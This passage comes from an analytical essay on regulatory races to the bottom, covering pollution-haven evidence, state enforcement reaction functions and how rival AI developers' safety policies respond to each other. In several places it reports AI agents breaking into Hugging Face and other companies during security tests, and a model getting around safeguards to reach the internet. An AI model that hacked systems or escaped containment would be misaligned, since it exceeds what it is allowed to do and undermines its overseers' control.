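In this example, the regulated counties lost 300 jobs and the industry lost 200 overall. Someone who assumed that the rules had not affected the unregulated counties would apply the full 25 percent to the regulated ones and count 500 lost jobs. The 40 percent figure is the unregulated counties' share of the gap between the two groups, not the share of lost jobs that moved, which is only a third here.

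The exact split is uncertain because nobody can observe how the unregulated counties would have done without the law. Curtis and colleagues calculated it for sales, which in their model fall by 8.7 percent in regulated places and rise by 5.1 percent in the others. They describe employment in the same proportions. The model predicts only about half of the additional plant closures in the data.

A rule can also reduce employment in the comparison group, which biases the estimate downward. Curtis and colleagues found that employment in supposedly clean industries fell by about 10 percent in regulated counties. If the rules caused that fall, Greenstone removed part of the effect he wanted to measure when he subtracted the change at clean plants. This could offset some or all of the upward bias in his estimates.

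### Used batteries cross the border

Companies can move more easily within a country than between countries, so Curtis and colleagues suggest that their results may be an upper bound on pollution haven effects abroad. But some industries cross borders easily. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2021) studies companies that recover lead from old car batteries. In January 2009 the United States cut its limit for lead in the air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic meter, while Mexico's limit stayed at 1.5.

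American exports of used batteries to Mexico had been roughly flat since 2005 but quadrupled between January 2009 and the end of 2014. A statistical test places the turning point between May and August 2009. Only 10 of the 15 American recycling plants running in 2007 were still open by the end of 2014. The researchers then compared the growth of Mexican recyclers with that of other Mexican metal industries.

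| Growth in value added | 2003–08 | 2008–13 |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican battery recyclers | 62.2% | 243.2% |
| Similar Mexican industries | 77.5% | −2.2% |

The recyclers had been growing more slowly than similar industries before the American rule changed, and they grew far faster afterward. This comparison also avoids most of the double counting in the Clean Air Act studies, because other Mexican metal companies had little to gain from a lead rule aimed at American battery recyclers. The production data cover only a few plants (8 in 2003 and 15 in 2013), so one large plant could strongly affect the growth figures. But the monthly trade data support the same conclusion and show much more precisely when the change happened.

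The move also harmed people near the Mexican plants. Tanaka and colleagues compared babies whose mothers lived within two miles of a recycling plant with babies whose mothers lived two to four miles away. After the American rule changed, the share with low birth weight rose by 2 percentage points more in the nearer group, from a starting level of 9.5 percent. The effect was concentrated in hospitals that served poorer families.

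Battery recycling is unusual because its emissions are expensive to clean up, yet batteries and lead are fairly easy to transport. Ederington and colleagues found that industries with high pollution costs tend to be immobile. International rules on hazardous waste also meant that American companies could ship used batteries only to Canada and Mexico, so the researchers knew which countries to check. The study shows that strict rules in a rich country can push a dirty industry into a poorer one, but not that they usually do.

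### Chinese cities and their neighbors

If nearby places gain from a rule, researchers can use more distant ones for comparison and measure the neighbors' gains separately. Zhang (2026), in *Pollution Haven Next Door*, did this for a Chinese program that in 2002 required 66 cities to meet air-quality targets by 2005. His data cover 65 of the 66, 128 neighbors outside the program and 69 cities farther away. The government had chosen cities with dirty air, so he weighted the distant cities so that their combined trend before 2002 matched that of the cities he was studying.

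Output in the neighboring cities rose by 16.2 percent relative to the distant ones, and sulfur dioxide emissions rose by 20.7 percent. Most of the extra output came from the dirtiest industries. In the targeted cities, those industries polluted less per unit of output, but total emissions did not fall significantly.

Earlier studies of the program found large reductions in companies' emissions, and Zhang suggests that their choice of comparison group may be one reason. Suppose a targeted city's emissions stay at 100 while its neighbor's rise from 100 to 121 because a smelter expands there. Relative to the neighbor, the targeted city appears to have cut its emissions by about 17 percent, although its air is no cleaner.

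Distant cities may be a poor comparison because they may differ from the targeted cities in other ways. Output in the targeted cities themselves rose by 13.4 percent relative to the distant ones, which is odd for a program meant to restrain heavy industry. China had joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and export growth might have favored the industrial regions where most of the targeted cities were. This explanation is less likely because Zhang found almost no effect in neighboring cities in a different province, and a general boom would probably have crossed provincial borders.

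Even a distant control group may be contaminated. *Evidence of Firm-level Pollution Leakage resulting from Clean Air Policy in China*, by Liu, Wang and Reiner, studied a different program, from 2013, using investment figures from companies' annual reports. Companies in the strictest regions invested more in subsidiaries elsewhere, both within 400 kilometers and at distances of 1,600 to 2,000 kilometers, so a control group of distant cities would have included some of the places that gained. The same concern applies to *Is There a Pollution Haven Effect?* by Lu, Wu and Yu (2012), which found that stricter rules in some Chinese cities cut foreign investment there by 25.6 percent. If an investor chose a city without those rules instead, the comparison counted that investment twice, once as a loss for the regulated city and once as a gain for the other.

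### Movement without weaker rules

All these studies are evidence that companies move, which is the first of Carruthers and Lamoreaux's two conditions for a race. None shows a government cutting its standards to attract companies. In the United States, a county's status depended on federal limits that local officials could not change, and the EPA could penalize states that failed to enforce the rules. Mexico gained a polluting industry without relaxing its lead limit, and in January 2015 it tightened regulation with new rules for recycling plants after reports about the dangers of lead.

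The Chinese case comes closer, because governments seem to have helped move production. State-owned companies accounted for most of the movement, and Zhang concludes that provinces used them to shift dirty production out of the targeted cities. But he measured output and emissions, not the neighboring cities' rules. Also, a province that moves its own factories to satisfy the central government is not competing for investment.

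This limitation comes partly from the method. To measure how companies respond to a rule, researchers want rules elsewhere to stay the same. If Mexico had relaxed its lead limit in 2009, Tanaka and colleagues could not have separated the effects of the American and Mexican changes. The cases that give the clearest evidence of movement are therefore poor places to look for governments responding to each other. Studying those responses requires data on the rules themselves.

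### AI laws as natural experiments

AI laws are a less promising source of natural experiments, although some parts of them could be useful. The table compares the main candidates.

| Rule | Notice before it applied | Companies bound | Possible comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models, August 2025 | One year | All that offer such models in the EU, with stricter duties for the most advanced | Models released before the deadline |
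| EU duties for high-risk systems, December 2027 | More than three years | Many | Systems outside the high-risk categories |
| California's SB 53, January 2026 | Three months | Mainly a few large developers | Smaller developers |
| New York's RAISE Act, scheduled for January 2027 | About a year | Largely the same developers | Almost none |
| Italy's action against ChatGPT, March 2023 | Almost none | One | Other European countries |

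The EU's AI Act, the broadest of these laws, takes effect in stages. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists eight dates between August 2024 and August 2028. Duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of them to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the reasons included missing technical standards and concerns from industry and member states.

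Companies had so much notice of the EU AI Act that it is hard to say when it began to affect them. Duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission says that it held compliance talks with developers during that year, and that most of the relevant companies had signed a voluntary code of practice. A comparison of company behavior just before and after August 2026 might therefore find no change, even if the law had already changed that behavior a great deal.

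Other events around that date also make the effect of the new powers harder to isolate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If OpenAI tightened its controls that autumn, it may have been responding to the break-in rather than to the new powers. The AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies, but lawyers disagree about whether the act applies, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

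The American state laws bind very few companies. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Most of these companies already had frameworks, so California's law may have changed their obligations more than their behavior. New York's law will mostly bind developers that California already regulates. Smaller developers are a poor comparison group because their models are usually less capable and pose different dangers.

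The small number of AI developers also limits what statistics can show, whereas Greenstone had more than 3,000 counties to compare. Suppose a rule binds one of 12 developers, and that developer then lengthens its safety tests more than any of the others. Even if the rule had no effect, that developer would have a one in 12 chance, or about 8 percent, of coming first. That is above the usual 5 percent threshold, so even the clearest possible result would not be statistically significant.

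Companies also sell the same AI models around the world, which contaminates the comparison group in a new way. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A developer must therefore either comply or keep the model out of the EU.

If the developer complies, American customers may benefit too. Suppose it used to test each model for four weeks, an EU rule requires six, and it now releases the same model everywhere after six weeks of tests. Comparing Europe with the United States would show no difference, although the rule had added two weeks of testing in both places. Improvements in unregulated places would therefore hide the rule's effect, whereas gains in unregulated places made the effect of pollution rules look too large.

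Comparing models rather than countries avoids this problem. Companies had to comply immediately for general-purpose models released from August 2, 2025, but have until August 2027 for older ones, according to Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*. Researchers could compare the documentation for models released shortly before and after the 2025 deadline. They would have to check whether developers had rushed out models to beat it, and account for newer models tending to be more capable. A similar exemption for high-risk systems could discourage improvements. Existing systems have to meet the new rules in full only after a significant design change, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so a company might delay a redesign just as factory owners kept old plants running.

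Rules on labeling AI-generated content may offer the best test. The EU AI Act requires companies to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a form that software can detect. New systems had to comply from August 2, 2026, while certain systems already on the market had until December 2. Between those dates, researchers could have collected images from new and old systems and checked them for marks. They could still request images through European and American connections to see whether companies apply the rule only in Europe. This would directly measure what companies do, and it would cover many more products than a rule for frontier models. But labeling costs little compared with lengthy safety tests, so competition might weaken the tests even if every company labeled its images.

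Public statements about compliance are a weaker measure. *Studying AI Act Mentions*, from November 2026, examined explicit references to the act on Hugging Face and found that, on pages for AI models, they mostly appear in the models' documentation. A reference shows that someone knew about the law, but not that the developer complied with it.

Italy's action against ChatGPT came closest to a natural experiment of this kind. At the end of March 2023, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks. Few people had expected this, and researchers could compare Italy with the 26 other EU countries, which the order did not affect, although many Italians could still reach the service by disguising their location. The episode can help researchers study what people do when they lose access to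 an AI product, but because the dispute concerned privacy and age checks, it offers little evidence on whether competition weakens safety tests.

### Delayed launches in Europe

A company that dislikes a region's rules can delay a product there, and a delay is easier to observe than a change in the company's safety tests. The Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, compiled a dataset of 375 language models released between June 2018 and May 2026. Euronews (2026) reports that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld at least 11 percent of the releases in the EU (about 41) and 7 percent in the UK (about 26).

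Comparing the same model in different places removes differences in quality between models, but it does not identify which rule caused a delay. Regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases, according to Euronews. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* attributes the delays mainly to data protection rules and finds no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any. The Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and nobody could yet enforce them. In nine cases the main cause was unrelated to regulation, such as a lack of computing power or unfinished support for local languages.

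The UK is also an imperfect comparison because it kept much of the EU's data protection law after leaving the union, so the gap between 11 and 7 percent cannot measure the full effect of that law. GovAI suggests that the EU enforced its rules more aggressively than the UK and was slower to clarify how they applied to language models. If so, some delays may have resulted from uncertainty about the rules rather than their strictness, and clearer guidance could shorten those delays without lowering any standard.

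Companies' explanations are not always reliable. In June 2026 Apple said that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not be available on iPhones and iPads in the EU at launch, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) reports that, according to Apple, the Commission had rejected its plan for a gradual launch over 18 months. A Commission spokesman replied that Apple had simply asked for an exemption and that nothing in the law prevented the launch. Researchers compiling a dataset would record a regulatory delay if they accepted Apple's account and a business decision if they accepted the Commission's, but in neither case would they record a dispute over AI safety rules.

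A delay can also be a bargaining tactic. When OpenAI launched a voice feature in the UK but not the EU in 2024, experts told Euronews (2024) that technology companies might be holding back products to pressure European policymakers. This resembles the threats to relocate that Barney Frank described, except that lawmakers can see that the product is missing. Researchers could look at what happens after lawmakers reject a company's demands. If the company then launches the product without making costly changes, the rule probably did not cause the delay.

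## Do governments and companies follow each other down?

To test whether governments respond to one another's rules, researchers estimate a reaction function, an equation for how one government's standard depends on its rivals' standards. In its simplest form, it is

*s*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ + *b* × Σ(*w*ᵢⱼ × *s*ⱼ) + *c* × *x*ᵢ.

Here *s*ᵢ is the standard in state *i*, and the sum is a weighted average of its rivals' standards. The weights *w*ᵢⱼ add up to one and reflect how closely the state competes with each rival. The slope *b* measures how far the state follows that average. The term *x*ᵢ contains controls such as income or unemployment, and the constant *a*ᵢ covers everything else about the state. If governments ignore one another, *b* is zero. A race requires a positive *b*, because each government has to move in the same direction as its rivals.

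Suppose two states each set their standard at 20 plus 0.6 times the other's. Both settle at 50, since 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 50. Then State One elects a governor friendlier to industry, and the 20 in its formula drops to 10.

| | State One | State Two |
|---|---|---|
| Before the election | 50 | 50 |
| State One's constant drops | 40 | 50 |
| State Two responds | 40 | 44 |
| State One responds | 36.4 | 44 |
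| State Two responds again | 36.4 | 41.8 |
| Where they settle | 34.4 | 40.6 |

State One's standard falls 15.6 points, 10 from the election and the rest from the two states' responses to each other. State Two's falls 9.4 points even though its own politics have not changed. Both standards stop well above zero because each response is only 0.6 times as large as the change that prompted it. With a slope of 1, each response would be as large as the change before it, and the fall could continue indefinitely.

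States with the same slope can also raise their standards. If State One's constant had risen to 30 instead, the states would have settled at 65.6 and 59.4. So a positive slope shows that states follow each other, but not whether their standards are rising or falling.

Researchers therefore also look for asymmetry. A government that fears losing factories has a strong reason to respond to a laxer rival and little reason to respond to a stricter one, so in a race the slope should be larger toward laxer rivals. This asymmetry can make a temporary cut permanent. Suppose that each year a state closes 60 percent of the gap with a laxer rival but ignores a stricter one. Both states start at 50, and a budget crisis pushes State One down to 40 for a year. State Two follows to 44. State One's budget then recovers and it returns to 50, but State Two is now laxer, so State One cuts again until both are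 at 44. Under the symmetric rule in the first example, both would have returned to 50.

### What American states did

In 2002, Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet estimated how American states respond to the stringency of each other's environmental policies, which they measured by manufacturers' pollution abatement costs. According to the summary in Konisky (2007), *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*, states responded to bordering states within two years and to more distant ones within five. But they responded only to states that had been stricter to begin with, so strict states seemed to be leading others to raise their standards.

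Levinson extended this work in 2003. The Reagan administration had given states more control over environmental policy in the 1980s, which should have intensified any competition between them. Levinson confirmed that states responded to their neighbors' abatement costs, but he found no convincing evidence that the response grew stronger after Reagan took office. He reached a similar conclusion for taxes on hazardous waste disposal.

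Officials can cut enforcement without changing any law, so a race to the bottom might show up there first. *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (Konisky, 2007) examined how states enforced federal air, water and hazardous waste rules between 1985 and 2000. States' enforcement clearly responded to enforcement in the states they competed with for investment. However, they followed their rivals both when this should have helped them attract investment and when it should have hurt. Konisky thought this was as much evidence for a race to the top as for a race to the bottom.

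In 2006, Neal Woods did find an asymmetry in how states enforced federal mining rules. He compared each state's enforcement with the average of its competitors. States adjusted their enforcement when they were stricter than their competitors but not when they were laxer.

*The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited* (Konisky and Woods, 2026) examines a longer record, covering 35 years of state enforcement of federal surface mining and air pollution rules. It finds robust evidence that states respond to one another in the asymmetric way that a race to the bottom would produce. For mining, the pattern is stronger under Republican presidents.

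Woods had already found the asymmetry for mining, so this is less of a reversal than it seems. The change is in air pollution, where Konisky had not found it before. Detecting asymmetry requires separate estimates of how states respond to laxer and stricter rivals, and the earlier 16 years of data may have been too few to tell a moderate difference from chance. States may also have behaved differently after 2000. Or the difference may come from the method, since Woods's gap measure and Konisky's 2007 models can give different results on the same data. Applying the 2007 method to all 35 years, and the newer one to 1985–2000 alone, would help separate these explanations.

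In earlier work, Konisky also tested whether the most vulnerable states responded most to other states' enforcement, as they should if states weaken enforcement to attract companies. He used four signs of vulnerability: a small economy, slow growth, mobile industries and heavily polluting ones. Only the size of the economy seemed to matter, and the evidence was modest. In several cases, the only states that responded were those that should have been least vulnerable, which is hard to explain by competition. Large, fast-growing states may have been copying each other's practices, which would produce a positive slope even if no state feared losing factories.

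Konisky also surveyed managers in state environmental agencies. The results, published in 2008, suggested that concern about losing investment influences some of their decisions. A survey can reveal a motive that inspection counts cannot, but a manager may not know how many inspections that motive prevented.

Most of these studies also examine one kind of policy at a time. If a rival cuts inspections, a state might keep its own inspections and offer companies a tax break instead. The slope for inspections would then be zero even though the states were competing. Fredriksson, Millimet and John List allowed for such responses in *Chasing the Smokestack* (2004) and found that states did respond to a rival's change in one policy by changing a different one. Studies of environmental rules alone may therefore understate competition and miss that some of it leaves those rules intact.

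### The California effect

Strict rules in a large market can also spread to other places. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's limits on car emissions. Carmakers need the Californian market, so they build cars that meet its limits. They then have less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere, and may prefer them to different rules in each state. Federal law allows other states to adopt California's limits for cars.

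In a separate 2002 paper, Fredriksson and Millimet tested whether California had a special influence on other states' environmental policies and found little sign of it. But they measured policy by abatement costs, which are a poor test of the California effect because a factory in Ohio can sell its goods in California without following California's smokestack rules. The effect should be strongest for rules about products.

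There is more evidence of upward movement in other countries. Holzinger and Sommerer (2011) studied the environmental policies of 24 countries from 1970 to 2005 and found a clear race to the top. They also found that countries sought international harmonization when competition was imminent. These results are compatible with Konisky and Woods's finding, because a government can adopt a strict law and enforce it weakly. Voters and foreign governments are more likely to notice a new law than a drop in inspections.

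AI rules that apply to every model sold in a market resemble California's car rules more than its smokestack rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company's practices align with legal requirements in California and the EU, and Anthropic has published its own compliance framework. However, OpenAI says some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires, so the laws may have changed its documentation more than its safeguards.

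### Moving together without competing

A positive slope can also arise when governments ignore one another. Suppose half the variation in each of two states' standards comes from national events that affect both equally, and the other half from unrelated local events. Regressing one state's standard on the other's would give a slope of 0.5, close to the 0.6 in the earlier example.

Mining enforcement is exposed to such common shocks because a federal office oversees the state regulators. In February 2026 that office restored the 2020 version of its "ten-day notice" procedure, which it uses to alert states to possible violations, according to Harvard EELP's *OSMRE Finalized Rule Reverting Ten-Day Notice Process to 2020 Framework* (2026). This could change enforcement in many states at once. Researchers can remove the effects of events that affect every state equally by comparing states within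 the same year, but a new federal procedure matters far more in West Virginia than in a state with hardly any mines. The coal states most affected are also the likeliest to compete with each other, so their shared response to a federal change could be mistaken for a response to each other.

The finding about Republican presidents therefore has two possible explanations. Weaker federal oversight may leave states freer to compete, as Levinson expected for the 1980s. Or a Republican administration may directly reduce enforcement in several coal states, making them appear to follow one another.

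Changes in the industry can have a similar effect. *The Industrial Organization of Regulatory Capture* (2026) examines how the coal industry's structure, including how much a few firms dominate it, affects its power to press state regulators for laxer enforcement. A merger between companies with mines in three states could therefore weaken enforcement in all three.

Even when governments respond to one another, a simple regression exaggerates how much. In 1993 the economist Charles Manski called this general difficulty the reflection problem. Someone who knows nothing about mirrors and sees a person and a mirror image move together cannot tell whether the image causes the person's movements or reflects them. Similarly, members of a group may behave alike because they influence one another, have similar characteristics or face the same conditions, and data on their behavior alone may not be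 enough to distinguish these cases.

If two states respond to each other immediately and their local shocks are equally large and unrelated, a simple regression estimates the slope as 2*b*/(1 + *b*²) instead of its true value, *b*. When the true slope is 0.6, the estimate is 0.88. When it is 0.2, the estimate is 0.38, nearly twice the true value.

Researchers usually try to correct for this with instrumental variables based on the rivals' characteristics, such as their income or politics. These are weak grounds for a causal claim if neighboring states have similar economies and governments, because the same characteristics then affect both a state's own policies and its rivals' policies.

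The weights are a separate problem because no data set records how much Ohio competes with Indiana. Researchers have to choose them, for example by giving equal weight to every bordering state or more weight to states with similar industries. Tests for asymmetry depend on whether a state is stricter or laxer than its rivals, and the choice of weights can change which it appears to be. The next table shows this for a state with a standard of 50 and two rivals with standards of 30 and 70.

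| Weight on the rival at 30 | Weight on the rival at 70 | Rivals' average | How the state appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | Level with its rivals |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 38 | Stricter |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 62 | Laxer |

If this state then cuts its standard, the cut is evidence for a race under the second set of weights and against one under the third. A useful check is to repeat the analysis with weights unrelated to competition, such as each state's position in the alphabet. If the slope remains, common shocks are probably producing it.

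### Local taxes and outside shocks

Economists who study local taxes have found better ways around these problems, and their results give reason for caution. Teemu Lyytikäinen (2012) used a Finnish reform that raised the minimum property tax rates for municipalities. The reform forced some municipalities to raise their rates, whatever their neighbors charged. If municipalities follow one another, the neighbors should then have raised their own rates, even where these were already above the new minimum.

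In the two-state example, a national minimum of 40 would work the same way. State One would have to rise from 34.4 to 40. State Two already meets the minimum at 40.6, but with a slope of 0.6 it would rise to 44 in response to State One's increase. Lyytikäinen found no such response among Finnish municipalities, though the usual methods indicated substantial competition when he applied them to the same data.

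Adam Isen (2014) used local tax referendums in Ohio to study whether one place's tax decisions affect its neighbors. A place where 51 percent of voters approve a tax is probably much like one where 49 percent do, so the outcome of a close vote is nearly random. Isen compared neighbors' taxes and spending after narrow approvals and narrow rejections, and found little or no effect. His estimates were far below those in earlier studies.

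Property taxes differ from pollution rules, and homeowners move less readily than mining investment does. But these studies show that the usual methods can find strong responses where there are almost none, which weakens every result above that depends only on a positive slope. Konisky and Woods's asymmetry is harder to dismiss. A shock that lowered enforcement equally in all states would not by itself make them appear to respond only to laxer rivals. A recession might, if it forced the deepest cuts on states with the largest inspection staffs, because those states' rivals look lax by comparison. Research on mining and air enforcement still needs a test like Isen's, in which something unrelated to competition changes enforcement in one state and researchers measure how its rivals respond.

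### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some AI developers have published part of their reaction functions, which state governments don't do. When OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause.

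The conditions would limit a race if OpenAI kept to them. If "more protective" means stricter than the rival, OpenAI could lower its standards only part of the way to a careless competitor's. The promised public acknowledgment would also give researchers a dated event to study, so they would not have to infer one from scores. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the conditions.

Anthropic's clause is older and has changed more. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, trace it through the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. Under the broader second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass,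 one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that language when it completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

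The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest available, has an appendix on competitors. The appendix's first two commitments concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
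| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The appendix contains no commitment for the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations too, and it has promised to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. It weakened promises about future models, including a promise of security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing them.

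Williams and Freund explain that the rewrite also changed the starting point. Anthropic used to start from a high standard and could lower it if rivals were careless. It now starts from a lower standard and will raise it if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. The two policies might lead to similar behavior if Anthropic had perfect information, but it expects that it will often not know enough about its rivals to tell which situation applies. That uncertainty now leaves the lower standard in place, whereas under the old policy it would have kept the high one. If every developer adopted the new approach, all of them could stay at the lower standard even though each was willing to go higher, the pattern that Gareth Porter called "stuck at the bottom".

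These clauses also suggest that the standard equation is wrong for AI. It assumes that competitors respond to an average, but a single careless developer can trigger OpenAI's clause, and Anthropic's second commitment applies only if every relevant competitor has strong safeguards. Suppose four developers each have a standard of 80 and a newcomer arrives with 20. The average falls from 80 to 68, but the lowest standard falls to 20. A researcher who used the average would see a small change in rivals' standards and might attribute a developer's large response to something else.

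Written clauses are still weak evidence of what a company will do. Anthropic says that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it rewrote its policy because of what it expected rivals to do. A statistical model that included only rivals' actual standards would miss this. Anthropic also had other reasons. If an AI model reached a danger threshold, the old policy could require very costly safeguards or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had. Anthropic may also have cited competitors as a convenient explanation for dropping a promise that had become expensive, as a politician who wants less regulation anyway can cite China.

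### Who moved first

Dates can rule out some cases of copying. OpenAI published its clause ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, so it was not copying the rewrite. It might have been copying Anthropic's second version, from October 2024, but both companies could also have reached the same idea separately.

A race to the top seems to explain only part of the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. OpenAI followed after three months, Google DeepMind after eight, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon after 17, in February 2025. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies had promised governments to publish such frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That shared deadline explains the timing of the later frameworks better than a response to Anthropic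 does. Imitation of Anthropic is a more plausible explanation for OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks.

A short gap between two developers' revisions is also poor evidence that one followed the other. Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions of its policy, five of them between February 24 and July 8, 2026, or about one every five weeks, so Anthropic was likely to publish a revision soon after anything a rival did that spring. The direction of each change and the reason given for it are more informative. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had left teams too little time to improve their methods. In May 2025 it excluded some threats from company insiders from one of its security standards because it judged that the dangers in question did not depend much on them. In April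 2026 it tightened oversight by letting the trust that helps govern the company request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. A researcher could code every developer's revisions by direction and stated reason, then test whether loosening is more common after a rival has loosened.

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But OpenAI's most visible change in the following months made its safeguards stricter. In August 2026 it added monitoring, introduced safeguards earlier in development, and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It did so after its own agents broke into Hugging Face and after it judged that its upcoming Astra system might have reached a critical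 level of ability in cyberattacks. OpenAI said the measures were part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the breach.

OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, so the framework's clause about rivals may change. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, says the company was still working on a framework for its new practices.

The Hugging Face breach shows why an outside shock is hard to find in AI. It changed one company's behavior abruptly, as a close referendum does in Ohio. But other developers could also learn something about their own models from it. After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic reported that its models had also broken into real systems during tests. If Anthropic then tightened its controls, it might have been responding to its own discovery rather than to OpenAI's new standard.

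### Responses to Anthropic's delay

The clearest recent example of a developer publicly tightening its standards is Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model, which Amodei (2026) announced on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also describes how he thinks one company can raise standards at others. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks that person to give this reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few candidates have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, but calls this "Race to the Top" a powerful way to counteract it.

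In a reaction function, this would be a positive slope caused by competition for staff. Amodei is an interested party, and he names no companies, practices or dates that a researcher could check. Recruiters could test his account by recording why candidates decline offers. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which could mislead other companies about how much the practice matters.

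Mowshowitz's more serious objection is that Anthropic may cause its rivals to move faster as well as to be more careful. Amodei admits that his strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. A study of safety practices alone would show the added care but miss the faster pace, just as a study of inspections alone would miss how states compete through taxes.

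OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as the essay. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, notes how closely it followed Amodei's announcement, but the longer timeline makes it unlikely that OpenAI was simply reacting to the essay.

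| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI announces tighter safeguards and says that some training is on hold |
| September | OpenAI delays training its most powerful models after one gets around security safeguards to reach the internet |
| By September 11 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tells staff that he might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals |
| By November 23 | OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes industry-wide limits |
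| November 30 | Amodei announces Anthropic's delay, and OpenAI publishes its essay hours later |

The events of the summer could have led OpenAI and Anthropic to act without either responding to the other. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, links Altman's remarks to resignations, warnings from former researchers and disclosures about AI agents escaping their test environments. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki's proposal, a week before Amodei's essay, already included a shared measure for the limits. OpenAI may have timed its essay because of Amodei, but it already held much of the position. One could even argue that Anthropic was following OpenAI, which had delayed training first, although Amodei says no incident prompted his company's decision.

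A shared proposal is also different from a change in practice that puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down has this effect. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's model, a delay of that length would lower Anthropic's odds against a rival by about a tenth. A rival that matched the delay would accept a similar disadvantage, while one that kept racing might use the six weeks to catch up. Training schedules over the next few months will be better evidence of whether rivals follow Anthropic than any essay published on the day of the announcement.

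### Do governments cite each other's AI rules?

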